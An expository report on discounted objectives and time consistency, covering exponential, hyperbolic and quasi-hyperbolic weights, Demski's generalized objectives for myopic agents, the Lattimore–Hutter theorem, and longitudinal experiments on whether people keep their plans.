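# Discounted objectives and time consistency: whether an agent that favours the present by design is inconsistent

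## Discounting, and objectives that depend on the date of decision

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. Economists use it to model saving and borrowing, and computer scientists use it to specify what an artificial agent should maximise. Under many discounting rules, the relative weights of two future rewards change as the rewards get closer, so an agent may plan on Monday to wait for a larger reward and then on Tuesday take a smaller one instead.

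People disagree about whether such an agent makes a mistake when it gives up later value for present value. On one view, it is following its objective, which puts extra weight on the present. On the other, it is inconsistent, because if asked in advance it would choose to bind its own future actions. The AI researcher Abram Demski presented both views in his October 2019 essay *Defining Myopia*, while discussing an agent whose choices a predictor foresees.

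### Rewards, dates and weights

Let time run in days, and let $r_i$ be the reward that an agent receives on day $i$. The number measures how good the outcome is on the day it comes. Uncertainty can stay out of the picture for now: the agent knows what each plan will bring. On day $n$ it can no longer alter what it received before, so it ranks its plans by the weighted sum

$$V_n = \sum_{i \ge n} f_n(i)\, r_i .$$

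Here $n$ is the decision date, the day on which the agent chooses and acts, and $i$ is the reward date. The weight $f_n(i)$ is how much one unit of reward on day $i$ counts in a decision made on day $n$. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all of them doubles the value of every plan and doesn't change how the plans rank.

One reason to weight rewards unequally is to favour early ones. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives another, technical reason for agents that may live forever. The unweighted sum of an endless series of rewards can be infinite, and if two plans both have infinite sums, the sums cannot be used to rank them. Weights that shrink fast enough keep the total finite.

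The usual way to make them shrink is to use a discount function, which sets the weight of a reward according to its delay, $i-n$. Three such functions are common in the literature.

Exponential discounting, which computer scientists often call geometric, sets

$$f_n(i) = c^{\,i-n}, \qquad 0 < c < 1 .$$

With $c = 0.9$, rewards at delays of 0, 1, 2 and 3 days count 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Each further day reduces the weight by a tenth. Lattimore and Hutter mention that the formula can be justified for an agent that dies with probability $1-c$ at every step and cares about nothing after its death. The choice of $c$ also determines how far ahead the agent can usefully look. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, puts the limit at roughly ten to twenty steps for $c = 0.95$, because rewards fourteen or more steps away together carry less than half of the total weight.

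Hyperbolic discounting sets

$$f_n(i) = \frac{1}{1 + k(i-n)}, \qquad k > 0 .$$

With $k = 1$, the weights on successive days are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. The first day of delay reduces the weight by half, the second reduces what remains by a third, and the third by a quarter, so an extra day of delay matters much more close to the present than far from it.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting imitates that shape with simpler arithmetic. It is exponential discounting with one extra factor, $\beta$, on everything that is not immediate:

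$$f_n(n) = 1, \qquad f_n(i) = \beta\,\delta^{\,i-n} \ \text{ for } i > n, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1 .$$

Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, works out a case with $\beta = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.96$, where the weights start 1, 0.77, 0.74, 0.71. The weight falls by 23 per cent at the first step and by only 4 per cent at each later step. Rasmusen prefers to write the rule as a bonus on the present, multiplying today's reward by $1/\beta$ and leaving the rest purely exponential. Since only the proportions between weights matter, the two versions lead to the same choices, but the second shows more clearly that the rule departs from exponential discounting only in its special treatment of the present.

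### The generalized objective

All three rules depend only on the delay, but an objective need not. Demski's essay defines a generalized objective as one that assigns to each decision $n$ a function $f_n$ from reward dates to real numbers, where $f_n(i)$ is how much the $n$th decision is supposed to value the $i$th reward. Demski adds, tentatively, that the weights in each $f_n$ should have a finite sum. An ordinary objective is the special case in which the reward of day $i$ has the same weight, $f(i)$, whatever day the agent decides. The words "supposed to" make the family of weights a specification of what each decision should aim at, which leaves open whether the decisions together serve a single aim.

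Lattimore and Hutter had described almost the same object eight years earlier, calling it a discount matrix. It has one column for each decision date and one row for each reward date. The entry $d_t^k$ is the weight that the agent gives at time $k$ to the reward at time $t$, which Demski writes as $f_k(t)$. They call a matrix "sliding" if its weights depend only on the delay between decision and reward, as in the three rules above. They wanted a more general definition partly because people seem to grow less short-sighted with age, which no sliding matrix can represent.

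The two definitions differ in which weights they allow. Lattimore and Hutter keep every weight between 0 and 1 and require that on each date at least one reward still to come has positive weight, whereas Demski allows any real numbers, including negative ones. Lattimore and Hutter are less strict about sums. Demski tentatively requires a finite sum, which rules out hyperbolic weights over an endless future because the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Lattimore and Hutter allow these weights if the rewards in the environment shrink fast enough, and they also offer a substitute with a finite sum (the hyperbolic formula raised to a power greater than 1). The difference over sums doesn't affect the dispute about inconsistency, since the cases that matter involve two or three days.

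The table sets out six generalized objectives, with the weights that an agent would use on day 0 and again on day 1.

| Objective | $f_n(i)$ for $i \ge n$ | On day 0, for days 0, 1, 2, 3 | On day 1, for days 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Exponential, $c = 0.9$ | $c^{\,i-n}$ | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, $\beta = 1/2$, $\delta = 1$ | 1 if $i = n$, otherwise $\beta\delta^{\,i-n}$ | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
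| Horizon of two days that slides forward | 1 if $i - n < 2$, otherwise 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Fixed last day, day 2 | 1 if $i \le 2$, otherwise 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Next reward only | 1 if $i = n$, otherwise 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

On day 1 the sliding horizon and the fixed last day give identical weights, but on day 0 the weights differed. The agent with the fixed last day already gave the reward of day 2 full weight, while the agent with the sliding horizon gave it none until day 1. Hutter points out that game-playing programs often use a sliding horizon, because searching a set number of moves ahead keeps the search small, and that agents built this way can change their minds.

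Under exponential discounting, the weight of day 2 also rises, from 0.81 on day 0 to 0.9 on day 1. But the weights of all the other days rise in the same proportion, so the relative weight of any two days stays the same. Under the quasi-hyperbolic rule, days 1 and 2 have equal weight on day 0, but once day 1 arrives, it has twice the weight of day 2.

The last row is the case Demski had most in mind. A prediction system should try to get each forecast right, without spoiling one to make later ones easier. An objective that values only the next reward gives the system no motive to spoil a forecast in this way. A later essay, *Open Problems with Myopia*, calls such agents "time-limited myopic" and recommends them for a similar reason. A machine that imitates a person and cares only about the present step gains nothing by imitating badly now to make its later task easier.

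Work on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, uses both the narrow and the wide notion. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) ties each weight to the date of the reward, so the agent never revises how much it values the reward at a given step. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, lets the discount function vary with the agent's age, though it notes that the exponential rule is used throughout the field because it is simple.

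### An agent that may have 6 or 10

Most of what follows uses one small example. An agent discounts quasi-hyperbolically with $\beta = 1/2$ and $\delta = 1$, so it counts an immediate reward in full and any later reward at half, however long the delay. It can have a reward of 6 on day 1 or a reward of 10 on day 2, but not both.

On day 0 both rewards are in the future. The 6 counts as $\tfrac12 \times 6 = 3$ and the 10 counts as $\tfrac12 \times 10 = 5$, so the agent plans to wait for the 10. On day 1 the 6 is immediate and counts as 6, while the 10 is still a day away and counts as 5, so the agent takes the 6.

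The same reversal occurs for other parameter values. On day 0, a quasi-hyperbolic agent compares $6\beta\delta$ with $10\beta\delta^2$. The $\beta$ cancels, so the agent plans to wait whenever $\delta$ is above 0.6. On day 1, it compares 6 with $10\beta\delta$ and takes the 6 whenever $\beta\delta$ is below 0.6. An agent that meets both conditions plans to wait and then takes the 6. A hyperbolic agent with $k = 1$ does too, because it values the two rewards at $6/2 = 3$ and $10/3 \approx 3.33$ on day 0, but at 6 and 5 on day 1.

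An exponential agent with $c = 1/2$ also weighs 6 against 5 on day 1 and takes the 6, so the two agents look equally impatient on that day. But on day 0 the exponential agent valued the rewards at 3 and 2.5, so it never planned to wait. An exponential agent with $c = 0.9$ plans on day 0 to wait (5.4 against 8.1) and does wait on day 1 (6 against 9). An exponential agent has the same preference on both days: it prefers the earlier reward if $c$ is below 0.6, prefers the later one if $c$ is above 0.6, and is indifferent if $c$ is exactly 0.6.

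The example is modelled on human choices. Lattimore and Hutter cite a 1994 experiment on delayed payments, which found that many people prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but prefer 100 dollars today to 110 dollars tomorrow.

### A change of weights without a change of tastes

In one sense, the agent's tastes do not change on day 1. On both days, it values the first reward at 6 and the second at 10, each as of the day it arrives.

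Two other agents, both of which weigh all days equally, could face the same comparison of 6 against 5 on day 1. One has unexpectedly lost half its liking for what day 2 offers, and the other has just learned that the 10 will arrive only with probability one half. Each drops its plan for a reason it did not have when it made the plan. The quasi-hyperbolic agent has no such new reason, because it already knew on day 0 everything it knows on day 1 about the rewards and its own liking for them.

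The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, built this separation into the mathematics. Strotz considered a consumer who spreads a stock of goods over time and correctly anticipates both future desires and future means. The value of a plan at time $\tau$ is the integral over dates $t$ of $\lambda(t-\tau)\,u[C(t),t]$, where $u$ is the utility of consuming $C(t)$ at date $t$ and $\lambda$ is the discount function. The decision date $\tau$ appears only in $\lambda$, so the only change as time passes is that $\lambda$ shifts to later dates.

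Strotz gives the example of a glass of champagne on September 26. A person may give it special weight because that day is a birthday or because it is close. The birthday is accounted for in $u$ and has the same effect whether the person decides in March or in August, while closeness is accounted for in $\lambda$ and has a greater effect as the day approaches.

The distinction between rewards and weights is more than bookkeeping in exactly the cases the dispute is about, where the weights can't be built into the rewards. Lattimore and Hutter report a proposal to drop discounting and have the environment give smaller rewards at later dates. This works when each weight depends only on the reward date, because one can multiply $r_i$ by its weight, call the product the reward, and set every weight to 1. It also works for exponential discounting, because $c^{\,i-n}$ is $c^{\,i}$ times a factor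 common to all rewards on a given decision date, and a common factor changes no choice. It fails for the agent choosing between 6 and 10, because no single pair of revised rewards puts the later one ahead on day 0 and behind on day 1.

The words "taste" and "preference" are used loosely, even by Strotz, who says a person's tastes change when training has altered the discount function itself. In this report, a taste concerns how good a reward is when it comes, and a preference is a ranking of dated rewards. The agent's preference between the 6 and the 10 reverses, but its tastes stay the same, and so does its rule, which is $\beta = 1/2$ and $\delta = 1$ every day.

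### Where the ideas came from

Most nineteenth-century economists thought that discounting for time was a failing. The philosopher Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, recounts that W. S. Jevons thought a rational person could discount future pleasures because they were uncertain, but not because they were remote.

The modern formula comes from Paul Samuelson's "A Note on Measurement of Utility" of 1937. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson used it as a means of measuring how much more useful one income is than another. Market purchases reveal only which bundle of goods a person prefers, not by how much. The way a person spreads income over time might reveal more, if one assumes that the person maximises a sum of utilities with the weight $e^{-\pi t}$ on the utility of date $t$, which is exponential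 discounting with $c = e^{-\pi}$. Samuelson remarked that the equations hold only for somebody who decides at the beginning of the period how to allocate income over the whole of it, so the decision date is fixed. He also did not offer the formula as a standard of rational conduct. Callender quotes his disclaimer that "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed".

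Strotz let the decision date move and asked whether a consumer who reconsiders will keep to the plan. He observed that theories with a fixed present had overlooked the difference between discounting by calendar date and discounting by distance from the present, because the difference has no consequences in those theories. Callender traces exponential discounting's status as a norm to Strotz's answer. Among the alternatives to exponential discounting, Rasmusen credits the hyperbolic formula to the psychologists Shin-Ho Chung and Richard Herrnstein in 1961, and the quasi-hyperbolic formula to Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, who used it in 1968 to model one generation's concern for the next. David Laibson applied the quasi-hyperbolic formula to the successive days of a single person in 1997. *An Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) still describes the additive framework as the common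 way to model choices among sequences of rewards.

Computer scientists took up the subject late. In 2006, Hutter found little work on anything but exponential discounting, and studied almost arbitrary sequences of weights attached to reward dates. One sequence gives the reward at step $i$ a weight of $1/(i(i+1))$, so the agent's effective horizon equals its age. At step 10, half of the remaining weight lies within the next ten steps, and at step 100, half lies within the next hundred. Five years later, the discount matrix allowed the weights to vary with the decision date too.

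Demski's essay reaches nearly the same formalism by considering how to design an agent. An economist infers a consumer's weights from behaviour, but the builder of an artificial agent chooses the weights and may want them to change with the decision date, as with the predictor that should care only about its next forecast. Demski therefore does not treat such an objective as a defect in itself, or as merely a sign of limited reasoning power.

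## What time consistency is, and what it is often confused with

Strotz asked whether a consumer who reconsiders a plan will "abide by it or disobey it", as quoted by the economists Strack and Taubinsky. An agent's weights are time consistent if the agent always abides by its plan, because the plan that is best by the weights of one decision date stays best by the weights of every later date.

A time-inconsistent agent may still carry out some of its plans. If the agent that counts every later reward at half could have 6 on day 1 or 20 on day 2, it would plan on day 0 to wait, comparing 3 with 10. On day 1 it would compare 6 with 10 and still wait, so an observer would see no inconsistency. Lattimore and Hutter therefore define time consistency over all environments, which makes it a property of the weights and not of the agent's record. They define an environment as any rule, possibly involving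 chance, that gives rewards in response to what the agent has done so far, so their definition doesn't cover environments that respond to a forecast of the agent's policy.

### One multiplier for each decision date

Lattimore and Hutter prove that weights are time consistent exactly when, for each decision date $n$, there is a single positive number $a_n$ such that

$$f_n(i) = a_n\, f_0(i) \quad \text{for every reward date } i \ge n .$$

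The weights used on day $n$ must be a multiple of those used on the first day, for all the rewards still to come. Their statement allows the multiplier to be any real number, but it must be positive because they exclude negative weights. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) explicitly require a positive multiplier in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*. Demski's wider definition allows negative weights, so it needs this explicit requirement, since a negative multiplier would turn the best plan into the worst.

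Half of the proof is immediate. If the weights of day $n$ are a positive multiple of the first day's, the value of every remaining plan is multiplied by the same positive factor, so the ranking does not change.

For the other half, suppose the agent chooses between a reward of $x$ on day $s$ and a reward of $y$ on a later day $t$. On day 0 it prefers the later reward if $y/x$ is greater than $f_0(s)/f_0(t)$, and on day $n$ if $y/x$ is greater than $f_n(s)/f_n(t)$. If these two thresholds differ, then for rewards whose ratio lies between them, the agent will plan one choice on day 0 and make the other on day $n$. So consistent weights must keep the ratio between any two dates fixed, which means both dates' weights must change by the same multiplier. Days 1 and 2 therefore share a multiplier, as do days 2 and 3, so the same multiplier applies to all three days and, by the same step, to all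 the rest.

In the example with 6 and 10, the threshold is 1 on day 0 and 2 on day 1. The ratio 10/6, about 1.67, lies between them. Any later reward between 6 and 12 would have produced the same reversal.

If a reward date has zero weight on day 0, it must also have zero weight later, because no multiple of zero is positive. This rules out both the sliding horizon and the objective that values only the next reward. The second failure is mild, because on day 0 an agent with that objective is indifferent among all the ways of continuing from day 1. Preferring one of them on day 1 therefore contradicts no earlier preference.

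Demski's essay states the requirement more briefly, saying that $f_n(i)$ should be a function of $i$ alone. Exponential discounting would fail this requirement if it were taken literally, because the weight of any given day rises as the day approaches. The wording needs to allow for rescaling, after which every decision date uses the same list, $c^{\,i}$. Lattimore and Hutter avoid the problem by writing the exponential rule in terms of the calendar date.

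### If only delay matters, the weights must be exponential

Strotz's result follows in two lines. Suppose that the weight of a reward depends only on its delay, so that $f_n(i) = g(i-n)$ for some function $g$. Applied to day 1, the theorem requires

$$g(i-1) = a_1\, g(i) \quad \text{for every } i \ge 1 .$$

Hence $g(i) = g(i-1)/a_1$. Each further day of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor, $c = 1/a_1$, and if $g(0) = 1$ then $g(i) = c^{\,i}$. When $c = 1$, there is no discounting. A factor above 1 would favour later rewards and is also consistent, but Lattimore and Hutter exclude it by capping all weights at 1. In *Diminishing Impatience*, the economist Halevy (2005) proves the same result in continuous time for a consumer who may die before using up a stock of goods.

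The derivation has two premises, that the agent is time-consistent and that the discount depends only on delay. Anyone who argues that reason requires exponential discounting, as in the arguments Callender examines, has to defend both.

Without the second premise, many more objectives are time consistent. An agent can give the calendar dates any weights and will be time consistent if it uses the same weights on every decision date. Lattimore and Hutter find that, apart from rescaling, no other objectives are consistent. Halevy credits Stuart Burness with a related generalisation of Strotz in 1976, in which the weight is the product of a factor for the planning date and a factor for the date of consumption.

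The weights might be 1 up to a fixed last day and 0 afterwards. They might also be a negative power of the date, such as $i^{-2}$ with days numbered from 1, which Lamont and colleagues call power discounting. Day 2 then counts a quarter as much as day 1, while day 11 counts 83 per cent as much as day 10. An agent with these weights grows more patient as it ages and never abandons a plan.

### A hyperbola that is consistent

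Even hyperbolic weights can be time consistent. Suppose an agent has no preference for early rewards as such, but may die before a reward arrives. If its risk of death per unit of time is constant and known, $\lambda$, it discounts exponentially, weighting a reward at delay $t$ by its chance of surviving until then, $e^{-\lambda t}$.

Now let the risk be constant but unknown. The agent should average the survival chances over the values that $\lambda$ might have. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* presents a result from Peter Sozou's 1998 paper on uncertain hazard rates: for a suitable spread of possible risks, the average is exactly a hyperbola. The spread that works is itself exponential, with mean $k$:

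$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}\, e^{-\lambda/k}\; e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+kt} .$$

With $k = 1$, the agent's chances of being alive on days 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, the same as the earlier hyperbolic weights.

If the agent is still alive on day 1, it has learned something. A high risk would probably have killed it already, so its estimate of the risk falls from 1 to 1/2. Its chance of reaching day 2 is now $\tfrac13 \div \tfrac12 = \tfrac23$, and its chance of reaching day 3 is $\tfrac14 \div \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$. Both chances have doubled. In general, an agent that has survived to day $n$ gives day $i$ the weight

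$$f_n(i) = \frac{1+kn}{1+ki},$$

which is the weight it gave on day 0 multiplied by $1+kn$. So the weights are proportional, as the theorem requires. The reason is simple: updating on survival divides every remaining chance by the same number, the chance of having got this far.

The hyperbolic agent that breaks its plans restarts the curve on day 1, using the discount weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 again, while the survivor uses 1, 2/3, 1/2. Suppose both agents can have either 6 on day 1 or 10 on day 2. On day 0, both plan to wait for the 10. On day 1, the survivor compares 6 with 6.67 and waits, but the other agent compares 6 with 5 and takes the 6.

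Halevy shows that this holds for other curves too. An agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and has exponential pure time preference keeps its plans however its risk of death changes over time. Its impatience diminishes with delay if and only if that risk diminishes. This is hard to apply to human mortality, because people's risk of death rises with age after childhood, and Halevy has to build a model in which people learn how frail they are fast enough to outweigh ageing. The risk that a promise will be broken seems to fit better.

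In Halevy's simplest case, a promiser either always keeps promises or never does. Suppose an agent thinks the two equally likely and has no other reason to discount. On day 0 it has the same weights as the quasi-hyperbolic agent with $\beta = 1/2$, and it also plans to wait for the 10. If the 6 is available on day 1, the agent concludes that this promiser keeps promises. It then counts the 10 in full and waits for it, whereas the quasi-hyperbolic agent takes the 6 despite having had the same weights on day 0.

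### An agent that always postpones

Lattimore and Hutter give an example of how bad the results of inconsistent weights can be. At each step the agent may stop and collect a reward or go on, and it can collect only once. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on towards 1.

Give this problem to the agent with a two-step sliding horizon, which looks no further than the next reward. At step 1 it sees 1/2 for stopping now and 2/3 for stopping next time, so it goes on, intending to stop at step 2. At step 2 it sees 2/3 now and 3/4 next time, so it goes on again. It reasons in the same way at every step, never stops, and earns nothing. (If it could foresee its own postponements it could plan around them, which leads to the theory of equilibrium plans.)

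An exponential agent with $c = 0.9$ plans at step 1 to stop at step 3, because stopping at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 is then worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583. At step 3, stopping immediately is worth 0.75 and stopping at step 4 is worth 0.72, so the agent stops as planned.

The example shows what inconsistent weights can do, but consistent weights don't guarantee a sensible result here either. An agent with no discounting and no last day has consistent weights but no best plan in this problem, because stopping one step later always gives a larger reward. Lattimore and Hutter also remark that game-playing programs with a fixed search depth rarely get into serious trouble of this kind, presumably because in most strategic games the reward doesn't keep growing slightly with each move of delay.

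Weights that are only slightly inconsistent do limited damage. To say how much, Lattimore and Hutter measure the distance between the weights of two decision dates by adding up the differences over the rewards still to come:

$$D(n,m) = \sum_{i \ge \max(n,m)} |f_n(i) - f_m(i)| .$$

Let every reward lie between 0 and 1. The agent's regret is the amount by which its actual course falls short of the best plan of day 0, judged by the weights of day 0. Their theorem states that

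$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \varepsilon + D(0,T) + \sum_{n=0}^{T-1} D(n,n+1),$$

where $T$ is the first date by which the best plan of day 0 has no more than $\varepsilon$ of value left to deliver.

Rescaling the weights changes the distance but not the agent's choices, so one should put the weights on a common scale before measuring the distance. In the example with rewards of 6 and 10, the weights for days 1 and 2 are 1/2 and 1/2 on day 0, and 1 and 1/2 on day 1. Halving the second pair gives 1/2 and 1/4, which differs from the first pair by 1/4 in total. Since rewards can be up to 10 instead of 1, the bound is 10 × 1/4 = 2.5. The agent's actual regret is 2, because it takes a reward worth 3 under the day 0 weights instead of one worth 5.

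A milder case is an agent that discounts exponentially with $c = 0.9$ but ignores everything fifty or more days ahead, as a program with a limited search might. Its sliding horizon makes it inconsistent, but the bound on regret is about 0.1, when a reward of 1 every day would be worth almost 10. Rounding errors in the weights are harmless for the same reason. Small differences can still accumulate over a long life, and Lattimore and Hutter construct an environment in which the regret comes close to the bound and grows with the number of steps.

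### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Economists often test for inconsistency by asking people to choose between sums of money paid at different dates. Whether this tests time consistency depends on which choices are compared. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three conditions that are easily confused.

Here $(x, i)$ is a payment of $x$ on day $i$, and $\sim_n$ means indifference on decision date $n$. The conditions apply to all amounts $x$ and $y$, all delays $a$ and $b$, and all dates $n$ and $m$ for which the payments are still to come.

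Stationarity concerns a single decision date. Moving both payments by the same amount leaves the ranking as it was:

$$(x,\, n+a) \sim_n (y,\, n+b) \iff (x,\, m+a) \sim_n (y,\, m+b) .$$

Time invariance moves the decision date and the payments together, so that the delays stay the same:

$$(x,\, n+a) \sim_n (y,\, n+b) \iff (x,\, m+a) \sim_m (y,\, m+b) .$$

Time consistency moves only the decision date. The payments stay where they are on the calendar:

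$$(x,\, n+a) \sim_n (y,\, n+b) \iff (x,\, n+a) \sim_m (y,\, n+b) .$$

Any two of these conditions imply the third. Start each time from $(x, n+a) \sim_n (y, n+b)$.

- Given time invariance and stationarity, the first turns this into $(x, m+a) \sim_m (y, m+b)$, and stationarity on day $m$ turns that into $(x, n+a) \sim_m (y, n+b)$. The two ends of the chain are time consistency.
- Given time consistency and stationarity, the first yields $(x, n+a) \sim_m (y, n+b)$, and stationarity on day $m$ then yields $(x, m+a) \sim_m (y, m+b)$, which is time invariance.
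- Given time invariance and time consistency, the first yields $(x, m+a) \sim_m (y, m+b)$, and the second moves the decision date back to give $(x, m+a) \sim_n (y, m+b)$, which is stationarity.

The last of these is Strotz's result in another form, with time invariance in the place of weights that depend only on delay.

No single condition implies another. The table shows this with five agents, each choosing between 6 on day 1 and 10 on day 2.

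| Weights | Stationary | Time invariant | Time consistent | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, $c = 0.9$ | yes | yes | yes | plans to wait, waits |
| Hyperbola that restarts each day, $k = 1$ | no | yes | no | plans to wait, takes the 6 |
| Survivor with unknown risk, $k = 1$ | no | no | yes | plans to wait, waits |
| Fixed last day, day 2 | no | no | yes | plans to wait, waits |
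| Exponential, with $c = 0.9$ on day 0 and $c = 0.5$ from day 1 | yes | no | no | plans to wait, takes the 6 |

Anyone designing an experiment can learn the most from the agent in the last row. Its answers on each day fit exponential discounting perfectly, but it still breaks its plan.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example of a person who cares about having wine on day 10 in particular. Stationarity fails because moving the options by a few days changes how the person ranks them. The person's preferences are still time consistent, because both today and on a later day they prefer wine on day 10 to no wine on day 10. Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency and none in stationarity. That seems right, at least for stationarity as a general requirement, since people have many reasons to care about a particular date.

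The distinction has practical consequences for groups. Suppose two people discount exponentially, one with $c = 0.9$ and the other with $c = 0.5$, and decide jointly by averaging their weights. On day 0 the average weights for days 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0.7 and 0.53. If they restart the average each day, so that the current day always has weight 1, they will plan on day 0 to pass up 10 on day 1 for 14 on day 2 (7 against 7.42), but on day 1 they will take the 10 (10 against 9.8). If they instead keep the day 0 averages permanently, they will never change their plan, though they will become more patient over time. Millner (2018) argues that consistent collective choice looks impossible only if one assumes it must also be time invariant.

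### Two preferences on one day

People often call it a preference reversal when someone would rather have 100 dollars now than 120 dollars in a week, and would also rather have 120 dollars in 53 weeks than 100 dollars in 52 weeks.

The person ranked two different pairs of options on the same day. These answers violate stationarity, but they are not a reversal, which would require ranking the same pair one way and later the other way. They would conflict with later conduct only if, a year on, the person took the 100 dollars then due over the 120 dollars due a week later. Predicting that choice from today's answers requires assuming time invariance, which here means that the person's attitude to a week's delay will be the same next year as it is today.

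The prediction can fail for the survivor with an unknown risk. With $k = 1$ and time in weeks, the survivor values 120 dollars next week at 60, so it takes 100 now. When both payments are a year further away, it prefers the 120. After surviving that year, it values 120 dollars a week away at $\tfrac{53}{54} \times 120 \approx 117.8$, so it still prefers the 120 and waits for it.

Specialists also confuse time consistency with stationarity. Lattimore and Hutter describe the people in the 1994 experiment on delayed payments as reversing their preference thirty days later. Janssens, Kramer and Swart (2017), in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, cite the same experiment as an illustration of non-stationary choice, which concerns a single decision date. Halevy (2005) remarks that every experiment on diminishing impatience he knew of took place at a single point in time. Researchers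 only expected that people would reverse their choices if asked again later.

### Asking people twice

To test all three conditions, an experimenter needs three answers from each person: one today about a near pair of dates, one today about a distant pair, and one about the distant pair later, when it has become near. The person's choices are stationary if the first two answers agree, time consistent if the second and third agree, and time invariant if the first and third agree.

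Halevy did this with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. Each student chose between 100 dollars immediately and various amounts a week later, from 99 to 110 dollars in one-dollar steps. The amount at which a student switched to the later payment measured how much extra that student wanted for waiting a week. The students also chose between 100 dollars in week 4 and the same range of amounts in week 5. Four weeks later, when week 4 had become the present, they made this second set of choices again without their old answers in front of them. A coin toss decided whether the old or the new answer about weeks 4 and 5 would count. Halevy analysed 117 students.

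The coin toss might have led some students to repeat an old answer just to be sure of the outcome, which would make them look more consistent than they were. So in a second version, with 59 students and a gap of five weeks, the students knew only that there would be a second part, and only their new answers determined the second payment. The results were much the same.

Janssens and colleagues ran their test among farming households in rural Kwara State, Nigeria. In April 2012, interviewers asked people to divide ten vouchers between tomorrow and a month from now, and ten between a date two months away and one three months away. A voucher for the later date was worth 200 naira, and one for the sooner date was worth between 100 and 200, so waiting usually paid more. Two months later the interviewers revisited 240 of these people unannounced, showed them how they had divided the vouchers, and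 let them change it. The maximum of 2,000 naira was about three days' earnings for those who had work, which is a lot for an experiment.

The two designs have little in common, but the shares come out close together.

| | Halevy, first version (117) | Halevy, second version (59) | Janssens and colleagues (240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and stationary | 35.0% | 37.3% | 37.1% |
| Consistent, not stationary | 12.8% | 5.1% | 19.2% |
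| Stationary, not consistent | 21.4% | 20.3% | 19.6% |
| Neither | 30.8% | 37.3% | 24.2% |

These figures count any difference between two answers as a violation, including slips. Ignoring differences of a single dollar raises the consistent share from 48 to 60 per cent in Halevy's first version and from 42 to 56 per cent in the second. In Nigeria, ignoring differences of a single voucher raises the share with no violations from 37 to 49 per cent. So perhaps half of the people in these samples, or somewhat more, kept to their plans.

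The middle rows of the table show how far a one-date experiment can mislead, since it would record only whether a person's answers are stationary. In Nigeria, 35 per cent of the people with stationary answers went on to change their plan, and 44 per cent of those with non-stationary answers kept theirs. Among Halevy's 117 students, the figures are 38 and 29 per cent. One-date answers are somewhat informative, particularly in Halevy's second version, where only 3 of the 25 students with non-stationary answers kept to their plan. But they cannot show whether any given person will keep to a plan, and they miss a large group of people who won't.

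Because any two of the conditions imply the third, everyone in those middle rows violates time invariance. Something about them or their circumstances changed between the two dates, and the obvious candidate is their finances. Janssens and colleagues looked at people who had little access to informal credit and had lost more than 80 per cent of their wealth between the rounds. Of these, 47 per cent had given stationary answers and then moved vouchers towards the sooner date, compared with 18 per cent of everyone else. Halevy has weaker evidence of the same kind. Of the 25 students in the first version who took every immediate payment on one of the 100-dollar lists, as someone out of cash might, only 4 were time invariant.

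This matters for the dispute about inconsistency because a person who runs short of cash has a new reason to want the money sooner, while the agent choosing between 6 and 10 had none. A student like that agent would be time invariant and would ask more for waiting when the earlier payment is immediate than when both payments are weeks away. Halevy found 3 such students out of 117 in the first version and 5 out of 59 in the second. The count is probably too low, since a student with quasi-hyperbolic weights who also ran short of cash would have violated all three conditions. The Nigerian experiment cannot provide a better count. Its soonest payment came the next day, so it could not detect extra weight on a strictly immediate reward.

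Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, also tested hyperbolic discounting longitudinally, going back to the same people, and by Halevy's account found no evidence for it. Studies that measure only two of the three conditions can sometimes settle the third by logic. If both hold, so does the third, and if exactly one holds, the third fails. If both fail, the third may or may not hold.

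A more basic objection is that money is the wrong reward to ask about. Discount functions weight a reward by when a person enjoys it, and someone who receives 100 dollars today need not spend it today. Halevy reports that Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found people inconsistent on average when they scheduled effort, but not when they scheduled money. He doubts the comparison because participants made their first decisions about effort in a laboratory and their later ones online. The objection still has some force, but it applies less to the Nigerian experiment, where most participants had no bank account and many could borrow little, so they were more likely to spend a payment soon after receiving it.

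## The argument that the agent correctly respects its own objective

On day 1, the agent that values every later reward at half its amount takes 6 immediately instead of 10 a day later. The defence of that choice has four steps.

1. An agent's weights can differ between decision dates without any contradiction on a single date.
2. The standard for judging an act is the agent's preferences at the time it acts.
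3. By those preferences, the agent does the best it can.
4. So it makes no error.

Demski accepts this defence only if the designer wanted short-sighted behaviour. In that case, the agent is "supposed to sacrifice future value for present" and does nothing wrong by doing so. The question is then partly about whoever chose the weights, not only about the agent.

### Short-sightedness by design

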